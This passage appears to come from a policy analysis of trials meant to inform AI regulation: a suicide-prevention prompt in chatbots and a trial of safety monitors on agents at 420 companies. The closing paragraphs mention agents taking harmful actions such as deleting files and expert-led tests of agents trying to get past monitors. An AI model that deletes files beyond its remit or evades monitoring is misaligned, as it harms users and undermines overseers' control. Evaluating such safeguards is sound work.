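Even a 15 percent reduction is optimistic. If a third of those who see the prompt contact someone they otherwise wouldn't have, that contact would have to cut their risk by 45 percent to reduce the overall risk by 15 percent. In the outpatient trial, 31 percent of the patients offered care management and 39 percent of those offered skills training took an active part, and neither group benefited.

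In a rulemaking, an industry lawyer would say that the panel is unrepresentative, because its members trusted a chatbot company's study with their medical records and most had been through an earlier crisis. The comparison with users outside the panel partly answers this objection. If those users write to friends as often as panel members do after seeing the prompt, the result is more likely to apply to them, although their friends may be less helpful. The lawyer would add that a study of one general chatbot can't justify a rule for every companion app. This is a fair point, and the regulator should either limit the rule to similar products or test the prompt on a companion app first.

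Suicide prevention groups could make the opposite objection, that the decision rule is too strict. If the prompt cut self-harm by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent about 1,000 cases for every million flagged users, yet the trial result would probably count against a mandate or be judged inconclusive. Rejecting such a cheap measure on those grounds is hard to defend. It would be better to run a trial with four times as many people.

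The most practical way to enrol 100,000 people is to link records without asking each person. Ethics boards let Simon and colleagues randomise patients before seeking consent, because the programmes posed minimal risk and a trial limited to people who wanted outreach would have had doubtful value. With the same permission, the chatbot trial could finish enrolment in weeks. However, the health systems in Simon's trial already held the patients' records and had told patients that researchers might use them. Linking chatbot accounts to hospital records for research is a much bigger step and would probably need a specific law.

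The weakest point of the monitor trial is its outcome measure. Harmful actions that occur in 4 percent of projects will mostly be minor, such as deleting files that someone can restore. The regulator is probably more worried about events like the break-in at Hugging Face, which are too rare for a trial of 420 companies to detect a difference.

A developer opposing the rule would also object that the companies that volunteered are unusually careful and that the models in the trial are out of date. Neither objection is very strong. Careful companies have fewer harmful actions to prevent, so the trial would more likely understate the benefit than exaggerate it, and the yearly rounds keep the models fairly current. But the developer could reasonably say that preventing file deletions doesn't prove a monitor can stop a determined attack. The regulator would need separate evidence of that, such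 as tests in which experts instruct agents to get past both monitors.
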